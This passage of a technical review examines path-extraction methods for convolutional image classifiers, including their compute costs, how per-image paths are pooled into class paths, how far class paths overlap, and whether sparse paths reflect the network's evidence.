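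Inhibitory inputs are again missing in the cancelling example, because their relevance is negative. But relevance propagation can include a neuron that helps by suppressing an inhibitor. The inhibitor's relevance and the suppressor's product are both negative, so the suppressor's relevance is positive. Tracing the effective path doesn't reach the suppressor this way, because it skips inhibitors.

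Xie and colleagues chose α for each of five networks by setting neurons to zero. At the chosen values, paths kept between 13% and 41% of the neurons per layer on average. Removing the path changed at least 95.8% of predictions, while removing all the other neurons changed at most 12.5%. The second test is more informative, because the other neurons made up most of each network and removing them still had little effect.

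To measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network, Xie and colleagues first group similar training paths within each class and merge each group into a single path. They then compare each test image, layer by layer, with every merged path of its predicted class. Each comparison gives a Jaccard coefficient, which falls into one of 200 equal intervals between 0 and 1. The coverage of a test set is the share of all intervals that its images reach. With ten classes, four groups per class and five layers, there are 40,000 intervals, and one image can reach at most 20 of them. A variant called ANPC compares the activation values along the path instead of the neurons it contains.

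When Xie and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the images in a test set with misclassified ones, coverage generally rose with the number of errors, and more steadily than older measures did. Coverage also correlated with how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.97 for sets of 500 images, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.99 for sets of 100, depending on the network. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of coverage. If a network assigns every image to one of ten classes, coverage can't exceed 10%, however varied the images are.

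### The time it takes to extract a path

Qiu and colleagues measured 1.43 seconds per image to find an effective path on AlexNet, compared with 106 seconds to learn gates. On ResNet-50, the figures were 68 and 406 seconds. The speedup falls from a factor of 74 to a factor of 6 on the deeper network, which has many more neurons to trace, while gate learning needs thirty updates on any network. Each gate update on AlexNet took about 3.5 seconds, which is very long for such a small network, so part of the gap probably comes from the implementation. Partial effective paths, which cover only some of the layers, took less than a second.

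NNSlicer is slower. Zhang and colleagues report about 39 seconds for one image on a ten-layer ResNet and 553 seconds on ResNet-18, where the backward phase took nearly all of the time. Processing images in batches reduced these times to about 3 and 40 seconds per image, respectively. Relevance propagation is far faster. Xie and colleagues extracted the paths of 1,000 images in 2.6 to 60 seconds, depending on the network. Relevance propagation works back through whole layers at a time and then requires only one ranking per layer, whereas the effective path method requires one for every neuron it keeps.

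These times matter most before a detector goes into use, because building class paths requires extracting a path for each training image. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this requirement. At the speeds Qiu and colleagues measured, processing a million ImageNet images one after another would take about 17 days on AlexNet and more than two years on ResNet-50. Using only 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes would still take 40 hours on AlexNet and 79 days on ResNet-50.

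Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for a few chains per class instead of extracting a path per image. They start with a random chain and swap one neuron at a time. They keep a swap if the chain then detects more abnormal images while still passing 95% of normal ones. This selects neurons that help with detection, whether or not they contributed much to the prediction, and it requires examples of abnormal images in advance.

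*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also drops contributions. It records an ordinary forward run, keeps the channels and neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, and links them into a graph using the network's weights. The criterion resembles Ptolemy's forward extraction with an absolute threshold, but the graph also preserves the connections. The method can still be slow, as building one graph for a ResNet-20 took 16 to 21 seconds on average. The paper also estimates 15 to 25 milliseconds per image with batch processing, about a thousand times less, but it bases its conclusions on the slower figure and recommends the system for offline analysis. CIGA (2024), the detector it uses for comparison, selects neurons by relevance propagation.

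The compute figures below come from different machines and programs, so only large differences between methods mean much. The two rows for Ptolemy give simulated time on its own chip.

| Method | What it selects | Direction | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | Channels that preserve the prediction | All layers together, by optimisation | 106 s per image on AlexNet, 406 s on ResNet-50 |
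| Effective path | Neurons and connections with the largest products | Backward | 1.43 s per image on AlexNet, 68 s on ResNet-50 |
| Ptolemy, cumulative threshold | Neurons with the largest products | Backward | 12.3 times an ordinary run on AlexNet, 195.4 times on ResNet-18 |
| Ptolemy, absolute threshold | Neurons with the largest values | Forward | 1.02 times an ordinary run on AlexNet, 2.1 times on ResNet-18 |
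| NNSlicer | Neurons and connections that explain departures from the average | Forward to measure, backward to select | 39 s per image on a ten-layer ResNet, 553 s on ResNet-18 |
| Neuron Path Coverage | Neurons with the highest positive relevance in each layer | Backward | 0.003 to 0.06 s per image on five networks |
| NeuroTrace | Channels and neurons above an activation cut-off, with their connections | Forward | 16 to 21 s per image on ResNet-20 |

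## Combining the paths of many images into one class path

To compare a new image with its predicted class, a detector needs a path for the whole class. Most methods extract a path from each training image and then combine the paths. Others first combine the images, by averaging or joint optimisation, and then select a single path for all of them.

### Taking the union

Qiu and colleagues build a class path by taking the union of the effective paths of all training images that the network correctly assigns to that class. Suppose three cat images have the paths {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}, where each letter is a connection. The class path is then {a, b, c, d, e, f, g}, which is nearly twice as large as each image's path. Four of its connections (d, e, f and g) appear in only one image's path, but the union doesn't keep track of how often each connection occurs.

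Ptolemy applies the same rule to neurons. Gan and colleagues point out the practical advantage that a new training image can be added to an existing class path without rebuilding it. An image that turns out to be mislabeled can't be removed in the same way, because the class path doesn't record which neurons came from that image alone.

How large the union becomes depends on how many images go into it. If a share p of a class's images use a connection, then n randomly chosen images all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The connection therefore enters the class path with probability

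$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of images that use the connection | After 10 images | After 100 images | After 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A connection that only one image in fifty uses will probably be in the class path after 100 images. After 1,000 images, roughly the number ImageNet has per class, the path includes even most connections used by only 0.1% of images.

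Gan and colleagues report that class paths start to saturate at around 100 images, and that adding more does not eventually select every neuron. A single image's path generally contains under 5% of neurons, but if each image selected 5% at random, 100 images would cover 99.4% of the network. Images of one class must therefore reuse many of the same neurons. The slowdown near 100 images is weaker evidence of this, because the combined path of any collection of images grows more slowly once it includes the common connections and only rare ones remain to be added.

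### Image-class similarity and the size of the class path

Image-class similarity is the share of an image's path that also lies in the class path of its predicted class, here called C. The rest of a normal image's path is what the image would add to C if it were included in the union, so similarity for new normal images approaches 1 as C saturates and stops growing. Suppose half of a typical path consists of connections that every image of the class uses, and the other half consists of connections that are each used by only 2% of images. After 100 images, C lacks about 13% of the rarer half, so a new normal image scores about 0.93. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, Qiu and colleagues found that nearly all normal test images scored almost 1, which suggests that those class paths were close to complete.

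However, the measure is biased toward larger class paths. Adding connections to C can raise the similarity of any image, including an adversarial one, but never lower it. A random path has an expected similarity equal to the density of the class path, which is 0.1 if the class path covers 10% of the network and 0.5 if it covers half. If the class path is the whole network, every image scores 1 and the comparison is useless. A class with varied images tends to have a larger class path, so an unrelated image will match it better just because the path is larger.

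The same bias affects comparisons between layers. Qiu and colleagues calculate similarity separately for each layer in deeper networks, and they found that the first convolutional layer of LeNet is much denser than later ones. High similarity is less informative in a dense layer. Subtracting the density d from the similarity and dividing by 1 − d would correct for this, giving a random path a score of 0 and a perfect match a score of 1. Their detector instead learns a weight for each layer, which can reduce the influence of uninformative layers but does not adjust for differences between classes.

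A higher coverage threshold θ also enlarges class paths. Gan and colleagues found that detection became slightly less accurate when they raised θ from 0.5 to 0.9, which they attribute to overlap between the class paths.

### How much of the network the pooled paths cover

Qiu and colleagues also pooled the paths of all classes into what they call the overall effective path, using θ = 0.5 and the whole training set. The last column of the table assumes that half of each network's weights are negative.

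| Network | Share of all connections | Share of connections with positive weights |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% | 27.6% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 34.4% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% | 83.4% |

The last column matters because the effective path almost never selects a negative product. Neuron values are zero or positive after a ReLU, so a connection with a negative weight is almost never part of any path. Much of the apparent sparsity follows from this rule and is weak evidence of how the network divides its computation. On Inception-v4, the pooled path may contain most of the connections that could have been selected.

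Still, a large part of the other networks is outside the union. ImageNet has over a million training images, so a connection that only one image in 100,000 used would almost certainly have entered the union. The trace therefore practically never selects the connections left out.

No class path can be larger than the overall path, so every class path on VGG-16 covers at most 17.2% of connections. An image of another class could still have a similarity well above 0.172 by chance, because its path lies mostly within the overall path rather than being spread randomly across the network. If a class path makes up half of the overall path, for example, the similarity could be around 0.5.

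Qiu and colleagues remark that the densities for learned gates are similar to theirs, although the gate densities come from single images. But Wang and colleagues counted channels rather than connections. If a VGG-16 path keeps 13.5% of the channels in each of two neighbouring layers, it keeps 0.135², or 1.8%, of the connections between them. Measured in connections, one image's gate path is therefore about a ninth the size of the overall effective path.

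### Whether gate vectors can be pooled

Qiu and colleagues also argue that gates can't be pooled directly. A gate can take any value from 0 to 10, so they reason that the description of a class must grow in proportion to its number of images. This is true if one stores every gate vector. For VGG-16, 1,000 images would give 1,000 vectors of 4,224 numbers each.

The claim that gate vectors cannot be aggregated is wrong as a general statement, because the lists all have the same length and order and can be averaged into a single list of 4,224 numbers. Each list can also be turned into zeros and ones with a cut-off, as Wang and colleagues suggested in 2018, and the results combined by taking their union, as for effective paths. In 2019, Wang and colleagues avoided having to combine lists by learning one set of gates for a whole class.

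Averaging gates can hide differences between images. A channel with gates of 0 and 2 on two images has the same average as one with gates of 1 and 1, although the first channel was essential to one image and irrelevant to the other. Gates learned together also compensate for one another, so the averaged gates may not preserve the prediction on any image. A union of paths can quickly cover most of the network, because each path already contains 13.5% of the channels. If the paths were independent, the union would cover 94% of the channels after 20 images. Real paths overlap more, so their union grows more slowly, but a union of whole channels will still lose detail sooner than a union of individual connections.

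Keeping the vectors separate preserves differences between images that an average over the class would erase. Wang and colleagues grouped the gate vectors of images within a class and found that the groups matched the layout of the pictures. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers squatting with their catch. When crowd workers compared groupings for 100 ImageNet classes, they preferred the groups based on gates in 52% of comparisons and those based on the network's last pooled activations in 22%.

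### Counting and clustering

Counting how often each neuron occurs is a simple improvement on the union. Xie and colleagues first divide the paths of a class into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. Within each group, they keep a neuron only if the share of images whose paths contain it exceeds a threshold β. With β = 0.6 and a single group, the three cat paths above would give the class path {a, b, c}, which is smaller than any of the three image paths, whereas their union is larger.

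The same thing happened on three of the five networks Xie and colleagues tested. The path sizes in the table are the average share of neurons kept per layer, at the settings they chose for each network.

| Network and images | One image's path | Pooled path | Predictions changed by removing the pooled path | Predictions changed by removing all other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 12.8% | 14.6% | 94.1% | 3.9% |
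| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 5.4% | 98.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 8.7% | 100% | 4.9% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 18.5% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 49.0% | 100% | 1.9% |

The strong results in the last column come from a test that is easier for a pooled path than for an individual one. Xie and colleagues tested each pooled path only on images from its own group, which all have the same predicted class, so a reduced network that always predicted that class would pass.

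Grouping helps most when the threshold is strict. On AlexNet with one group per class, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 shrank the path from 17.3% to 5.7% of neurons, and removing this smaller path changed only 50.9% of predictions. With ten groups and β still at 0.9, the path kept 8.6% of neurons, and removing it changed 92.9% of predictions. Some neurons are evidently common within one kind of image but too rare in the whole class to pass the threshold.

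Xie and colleagues conclude that a network can process images of the same class in different ways. On the digits, two paths from the same group had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.71, while two paths from different groups of the same digit had 0.38, about the same as paths from different digits. But the groups are probably very uneven, and each digit seems closer to having one main path with some outliers than four alternative routes. The average over all pairs within a digit was 0.63. If these are simple averages over pairs, about three-quarters of pairs must fall in the same group, compared with one quarter if the four groups were equal in size.

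For vision transformers, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that introduced gates) count how often a class's images select each neuron and keep all the frequencies. *Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters the training images' activations at each layer and defines an image's path as the sequence of clusters it falls into, so a network with five such layers gives a path of five labels.

*Certified Circuits* adds a guarantee that the path is stable when a few of the class's images change. It deletes images from the class at random, selects a set of neurons using those that remain, and repeats this many times. It keeps a neuron if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ, rejects it if almost no runs select it, and abstains otherwise. Suppose each run deletes each image with probability 0.9, and someone changes r images in the class. A run deletes all r of them with probability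 0.9ʳ, and the change then has no effect on that run. The share of runs that select a neuron can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. With τ = 0.95, more than half of the runs would still select a kept neuron after changes to up to five images.

The study ranks neurons by an average score, but applying the same procedure to a union shows how easily a single image can change the union. A connection that occurs in m images is missing from a run only if the run deletes all m. It must therefore occur in at least 29 images to be selected in over 95% of runs, whereas an ordinary union includes any connection that occurs in at least one image.

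### Selecting one path for all the images together

The alternative is to pool the images before selecting anything. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, do this for vision transformers, using a varied set of correctly classified images of one class. They replace a connection's signal with the signal from a copy of the image without the object, and remove the connection if the class's score hardly changes. Connections that matter to only a few images have little influence on this decision, so they tend to be removed instead of accumulating. Even so, according to *Certified Circuits*, swapping a few images for equivalent ones can unpredictably change which part of a network such methods select.

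An earlier and much simpler method only ranks the filters. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen worked with a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they ranked the filters by their average activation on images of the class, multiplied by how strongly small changes in that activation affect the class score. They kept the top 10% of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers (about 52 of 512) and left the earlier layers intact because these detect colours and edges that all classes need. They also set the constants added to the final class scores to zero. They did not retrain the network, which shrank from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes.

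Each of the ten resulting networks only has to decide whether an image belongs to its class. Performance varied little between classes. The true positive rate averaged 98.6% and ranged from 95% (for cats) to 100%, while the false positive rate averaged 11.0% and ranged from 9.1% to 12.6%.

When nine out of ten images belong to other classes, an 11% false-positive rate produces about as many wrong acceptances as correct ones. Among 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class, such a network would correctly accept 986 images and wrongly accept 990. An ordinary ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 errors in total, or about 100 wrong acceptances per class, a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The selected filters are enough to recognise a class, but the reduced networks have lost much of the full network's ability to reject images from other classes.

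## How much the paths of different classes differ

Comparing an image with the path of its predicted class is informative only if other classes have different paths. Qiu and colleagues report that paths differ between classes, which they call path specialization, and Gan and colleagues describe class paths as distinctive. Both groups' main evidence is the average overlap between pairs of class paths.

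### The measured overlaps

Qiu and colleagues measured the first row of the table, and Gan and colleagues measured the others.

| Network and classes | What the paths contain | Average overlap | Highest overlap given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, ten digits | Connections | about 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AlexNet, ten ImageNet classes | Neurons | 0.362 | 0.382 |
| ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes | Neurons | 0.376 | 0.409 |
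| VGG-16, ImageNet | Neurons | 0.415 | |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | Neurons | 0.288 | |
| ResNet-18, ten CIFAR-10 classes | Neurons | 0.612 | 0.651 |

The LeNet figures are Jaccard coefficients. Qiu and colleagues interpret the average of 0.5 as half common and half distinctive, which is true of the two paths combined, but more than half of each path is shared. For example, if two class paths have 30 connections each and share 20, their union has 40 and the coefficient is 0.5, while two-thirds of each path also belongs to the other class. At 0.6, the coefficient for the digits 5 and 8, the shared part of each path rises to three-quarters.

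The neuron figures aren't comparable with the LeNet row, because two classes can use the same neurons through different connections. In the toy network, one class might use the connections from A1 to B1 and from A3 to B2, while another uses those from A1 to B2 and from A3 to B1. They would share all their neurons but none of their connections. Gan and colleagues also don't give a formula for comparing two classes. When they compare an image with a class, they divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the image's path. If they divided by the size of one class path here, the 0.362 for AlexNet would correspond to a Jaccard coefficient of 0.22, assuming paths of equal size.

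They attribute the high overlap on CIFAR-10 to similarity between its classes, such as cats and dogs. Their own figures make it doubtful that this is the main reason. The highest overlap they found across all 1,000 ImageNet classes was 0.44, even though ImageNet has pairs as similar as tabby cat and tiger cat. The average CIFAR-10 pair overlaps by 0.61, even though it is more like ship and frog than cat and dog. The two datasets were tested on different networks, and CIFAR-10 has several times more training images per class, which enlarges the unions. Either difference could matter more than how similar the classes look.

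Differences in path size can also explain low overlaps. The digit 1 has an average overlap of about 0.35 with the other digits, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its unusual shape. But a simple shape may also have a small path. If the path of "1" were 35% as large as the others and lay wholly inside them, the Jaccard coefficient would also be 0.35, even though "1" would have no connections of its own. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore also divide the shared part by the smaller of the two sets, which would give 1 in this example. In their network trained to add and multiply, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard coefficient could not have exceeded about 0.26.

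For ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of ImageNet classes one after another and recorded the density of the result. It rose quickly at first and much more slowly after about 50 classes. They relate this to the roughly 100 basic categories in ImageNet, since a new class from a category already included should add little. However, the growth of any such union slows as more paths are added. If each class used a random 5% of the connections that appear in any path, 50 classes would cover 92% of those connections, even without categories. A useful control would be to merge the paths of equally large groups of images drawn at random from all classes. If the density rose as fast, the growth would reflect the number of images rather than the number of classes.

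### Chance overlap

Suppose two sets each contain a random share d of a network's connections. They have d² of the connections in common and together cover 2d − d², so their expected Jaccard coefficient is

$$\frac{d^2}{2d-d^2} = \frac{d}{2-d}$$

On LeNet, the paths of all ten digits together cover 13.8% of the connections. No single digit's path can be larger than that, so random paths of the same size would overlap by at most 0.07. The measured overlap of 0.5 is at least seven times higher, so the digits' paths are very similar relative to the whole network.

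Arguably, most connections never had a chance of being selected, so the fair comparison should include only those that appear in at least one path. If each class path were a random two-thirds of this pool, the overlap between two paths would be (2/3)/(4/3), which is again 0.5. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore compatible with paths that are unrelated to class.

It is also compatible with strong specialization. The table compares two imaginary networks, each with ten classes and a pool of 120 connections. In the first, each class path is a random draw from the pool. In the second, all classes share a core of 20 connections and each class has ten of its own.

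| | Random draw | Core plus private part |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in each class path | 80 | 30 |
| Connections that two classes share | about 53 | 20 |
| Connections in the union of two classes | about 107 | 40 |
| Jaccard coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Connections that only one class uses | practically none | 100 of 120 |

The size of the class paths or the number of classes that use each connection can distinguish these networks, but the average overlap cannot. The same applies to the neuron figures. Random class paths on AlexNet would have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.362 if each covered 53% of the neurons, so that coefficient means something different for class paths that cover 20% or 60%.

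Some recent work does state the overlap expected by chance, which readers need to judge whether a measured overlap is large. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose removal harmed accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were independent.

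### Comparing a class with itself

A more direct baseline is the overlap between two class paths for cats, each built from a random half of the cat training images. If these two paths overlap by 0.9 and the cat and dog paths overlap by 0.5, the difference between the classes is real. If the two cat paths overlap by only 0.55, most of the apparent difference between cats and dogs comes from which images went into each union.

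The second outcome is quite possible, because a union keeps connections that very few images use. Suppose every image of a class uses the same 100 connections, and 400 others each appear in one image out of 1,000. A class path built from 500 images will contain the 100 common connections and about 157 of the rare ones. A path built from 500 other images will also contain about 157 rare connections, but only about 62 of them will be in the first path. The two paths then share about 162 connections out of a union of 353, an overlap of 0.46, which is lower than the average overlap between two different digits on LeNet. The image-class similarity of a new image would still be above 0.99, since nearly all the connections in its path are common ones. The near-perfect similarities that Qiu and colleagues found for normal digits therefore don't rule out the second outcome.

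The studies of effective paths do not appear to report a split-half figure. The most similarly defined measures come from software modularization, which cuts a network into one reusable part per class. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) define the cohesion of a class as the average Jaccard coefficient between the filter sets of its individual images, and the coupling of two classes as the coefficient between the unions of each class's sets. The difference between cohesion and coupling isn't meaningful, because cohesion compares small sets from single images and coupling compares large unions. The coupling of two classes could exceed the cohesion of either simply because the unions are larger.

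Xie and colleagues make a fair comparison, although only between the paths of single images. Two images of the same digit had more similar paths on average than two images of different digits, so class affects the path, at least for handwritten digits on a five-layer network. It is still unknown how much of that difference remains when the paths of thousands of images are combined in a union.

### Class information from layer to layer

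Wang and colleagues used their gate vectors for another test, which doesn't require pooling. They took the gates of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in VGG-16, one layer at a time, and grouped similar vectors with two standard clustering algorithms, without using the class labels. Then they compared the groups with the true classes using three scores. Homogeneity is high when each group contains images of only one class, completeness is high when all images of a class fall into the same group, and the V-measure combines the two. All three scores generally rose from the first convolutional layer to the thirteenth. In a two-dimensional map of the gates, images of one class also appeared closer together in later layers.

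The raw homogeneity scores also need a baseline. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, putting images at random into 1,000 groups of 50 gives a homogeneity of about 0.44. The score is this high because a random group of 50 contains nearly 50 different classes, which is still far fewer than 1,000. A score of 0.5 in an early layer would therefore be close to chance, so the rise in scores with depth is better evidence that paths differ by class than the scores themselves.

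It is also unclear how much class information the gates add to the network's ordinary activations. These activations also separate classes better in later layers, because that is how the network arrives at a prediction, and the gates are learned to preserve that prediction. Clustering each layer's activations in the same way would show whether the choice of channels carries any additional class information. Closely related classes remain hard to separate. In one example, Wang and colleagues found that the gates of tabby and tiger cats overlapped so much that an image altered from one class to the other could hardly be told apart by its path.

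### Does removing a path harm only its class?

If a class path is specific to its class, removing it should not impair recognition of other classes. Whole class paths in LeNet overlap too much for this test. With an overlap of 0.5 and equal sizes, removing one digit's path also removes two-thirds of the average other digit's path. A fair test has to remove only the parts that matter much more to one class than to the rest. Researchers studying single units have looked for such parts since before routing paths were introduced.

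The older measure is a unit's class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They set units to zero one by one and found that selective units were no more important than others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was actually negative, at −0.43. They also found that batch normalization, which most later networks use, makes channels less selective while increasing the information that each carries about the classes overall.

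Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018) pointed out that averaging damage over all classes hides damage to a few. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates such figures somewhat, but with 200 test images per class, a 10-point loss is still 20 images. Selectivity predicted this worst-class damage well, so the two studies are compatible.

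Zhou and colleagues then removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing the same number of random units made hardly any difference. Some units mattered to several classes. The bed unit mattered for several kinds of room, and a unit for waterfalls also mattered for fountains and hot springs.

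Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective units to learn the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding the selectivity index to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity to about 40% of its usual level with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Networks can therefore classify well with units that respond similarly to all classes, and methods that select channels one at a time would presumably find heavily overlapping class paths in them.

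Csordás and colleagues instead looked for specialization in individual weights, because two tasks can use the same unit but rely on different weights feeding into it. They froze a trained network's weights and learned an on/off mask over them for each task. In convolutional image classifiers, they found weights responsible for a single class, and removing these substantially reduced accuracy on that class. They had not expected this, because such classifiers are thought to rely heavily on shared features. The errors after removal also showed which classes depended on similar features. The researchers avoided drawing conclusions from the amount of overlap wherever they could, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect.

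### Groups of channels found by their contributions

The most extensive recent evidence on convolutional networks comes from Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, looks for channels that act together:

1. Estimate how much each neuron contributed to the winning score with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effect of small changes along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.
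2. Add the positive contributions within each channel, giving one number per channel for each image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers. It learns a collection of patterns, called modes, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the contributions for any image.
4. Find the modes that are most active on images of a given class, and remove or keep the channels with the largest weights in them.

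The first three steps do not use class labels, but in a ResNet-50 the modes still tracked ImageNet classes better than single channels did. They also did better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle of the network.

Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could accurately recognise black widows and nothing else. Melander and colleagues repeated the comparison across all 1,000 classes. Channels chosen by contribution were more class-specific than channels chosen by activation, and removing fewer of them was enough to eliminate recognition of the class. Specificity increased with depth and rose sharply between the sixth and seventh of the network's sixteen blocks.

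This is considerably better evidence for class-specific sets of channels than the overlap figures, because it measures the effect on other classes. However, the modes and the test images came from the same 50,000 validation images, so the selection of modes may partly fit those images. The comparison class was also random. A random ImageNet class is rarely a spider, so the test could easily miss damage to tarantulas or garden spiders, where shared features would show up.

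The same approach worked less well in a vision transformer, where removing the units most prominent in the activation modes of the deeper half harmed other classes more than the intended one. A unit can be highly active on a class and still lower that class's score, so path methods that select units by activation may select the wrong ones.

Studies of audio models have used stricter controls. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) points out that with only two classes, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will look specific to the class it favours. Its controls resemble those in *Artificial Unintelligence*. It compared each selected set with 20 random sets of the same size, and compared the sets with the strongest effects with 20 more that also matched in activity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) also found that silencing class-specific neurons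 changed a music classifier more than silencing random ones, though the neurons in that test were "specific" to both classical music and jazz. A similar experiment on routing paths would remove the part of a class's path that other classes use least, and measure the damage to that class, its nearest relatives and unrelated classes. It would then compare this with the damage from removing random sets matched in size and activity.

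### Networks trained to separate their classes

Class-specific paths can also be produced on purpose. The controlling modules of Li and colleagues switch filters on or off for every image. On a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, they counted how many filters were on for some images and off for others:

| Training objective besides accuracy | Filters that depend on the image | Filters always on | Accuracy |
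|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 86.45% | 93.17% |
| Use few filters | 0.24% | 40.16% | 92.94% |
| Use few filters, and make the class predictable from the switches | 29.00% | 38.45% | 92.99% |
| As above, and match each filter's output to its switch | 30.27% | 34.49% | 93.08% |

Without an added training objective, the module selected practically the same filters for every image. When it had to use fewer filters, it switched the same ones off for all images, as ordinary pruning does. The selection varied only when training also rewarded predicting the class from the switches. The separation of classes in these networks therefore results from that objective, and is little evidence that an ordinary network routes its classes separately. The results do show that a network can be trained to route classes separately with almost no loss of accuracy. Filters in an ordinary network still respond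 with different strengths to different images, but the switches don't record this.

The trained switches also show how deep in the network the paths of different classes separate. In a VGG-16 with such modules, Li and colleagues took images from eight categories and tested at each layer whether their selections fell into separate groups. Animals and artefacts did not separate until the seventh convolutional layer, and breeds of dog did not until the ninth. Even in the last convolutional layer, 60 filters were on for all 50,000 validation images. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) found a similar pattern. Its training method penalised similarity between classes in every layer, but classes still shared most neurons in the first layers, and class-specific neurons emerged only deeper in the network.

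Qi and colleagues trained networks to use similar filters for images of one class and different filters for images of different classes. The resulting class modules kept 14.58% of the filters on average, compared with 56.76% for modules that an earlier method had extracted from ordinarily trained networks. Accuracy fell by 1.13 points, compared with 2.89 points for the earlier method. The formula for chance overlap gives 0.40 for two random modules that each keep 56.76% of the filters and 0.08 for two that each keep 14.58%, so smaller modules would overlap much less even if the selection ignored the classes. Qi and colleagues also cite a method that keeps 76.21% of the weights, which means any two of its modules must share at least 52% of the weights.

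In other cases, the search favors modules that differ from each other. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) cuts modules out of trained networks and includes the Jaccard distance between them in the search objective. Without that term, the search could achieve high accuracy by letting every module keep all the filters. The term is sensible for making reusable parts, but it means the distance between modules isn't independent evidence that the original network handled its classes separately.

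### Units that serve several classes

Much of the overlap between classes probably comes from shared features. When Li and colleagues covered the wheels in pictures of cars, bicycles and motorcycles, the same filter switched off in all three. Another filter switched off whenever they covered a cat's eyes, nose or mouth, so it seems to depend on the whole face. Melander and colleagues found modes closely tied to violins that responded to shiny wood and to hands, including in pictures of other classes. In Zhou and colleagues' network, removing a unit for signs on a white background harmed the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little else in common.

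Classes can differ in their combination of units without having any units of their own. Ten units, taken five at a time, give 252 classes distinct paths, with each unit serving half of the classes. This suits a classifier, since it has to learn each feature only once, but it is less convenient for comparing paths. Two of these classes can share four of their five units, and an image of one would then have a similarity of 0.8 to the class path of the other. The two paths differ only in the fifth unit, and a measure that counts all units equally gives that unit no more weight than any of the four shared ones.

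## Whether a sparse path carries the evidence the network used

Methods that learn gates or prune a network accept a path if it reproduces the network's prediction. Khakzar and colleagues argued in 2021 that a path can meet this criterion and still have little to do with how the network reached that prediction. They were criticizing the pruning objective, which is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output when all other neurons are set to zero. Wang and colleagues solve a softened version of the same problem when they learn gates.

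### The objection, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ReLU network describes an image through the neurons that are active on it. A positive value means that a neuron's feature is in the image, and zero means that the feature is missing.
2. A neuron that is inactive on an image contributes nothing to the output for that image.
3. Removing an active neuron changes the sums in the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were inactive.
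4. A pruned network can therefore produce the right output through neurons that contributed nothing to it originally. Such a path is an artefact of the pruning.

Khakzar and colleagues prove the second premise using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the N neurons of one layer. Let f(S) be the output when the neurons in the set S keep their values and the rest of the layer is set to zero. The Shapley value of neuron j is

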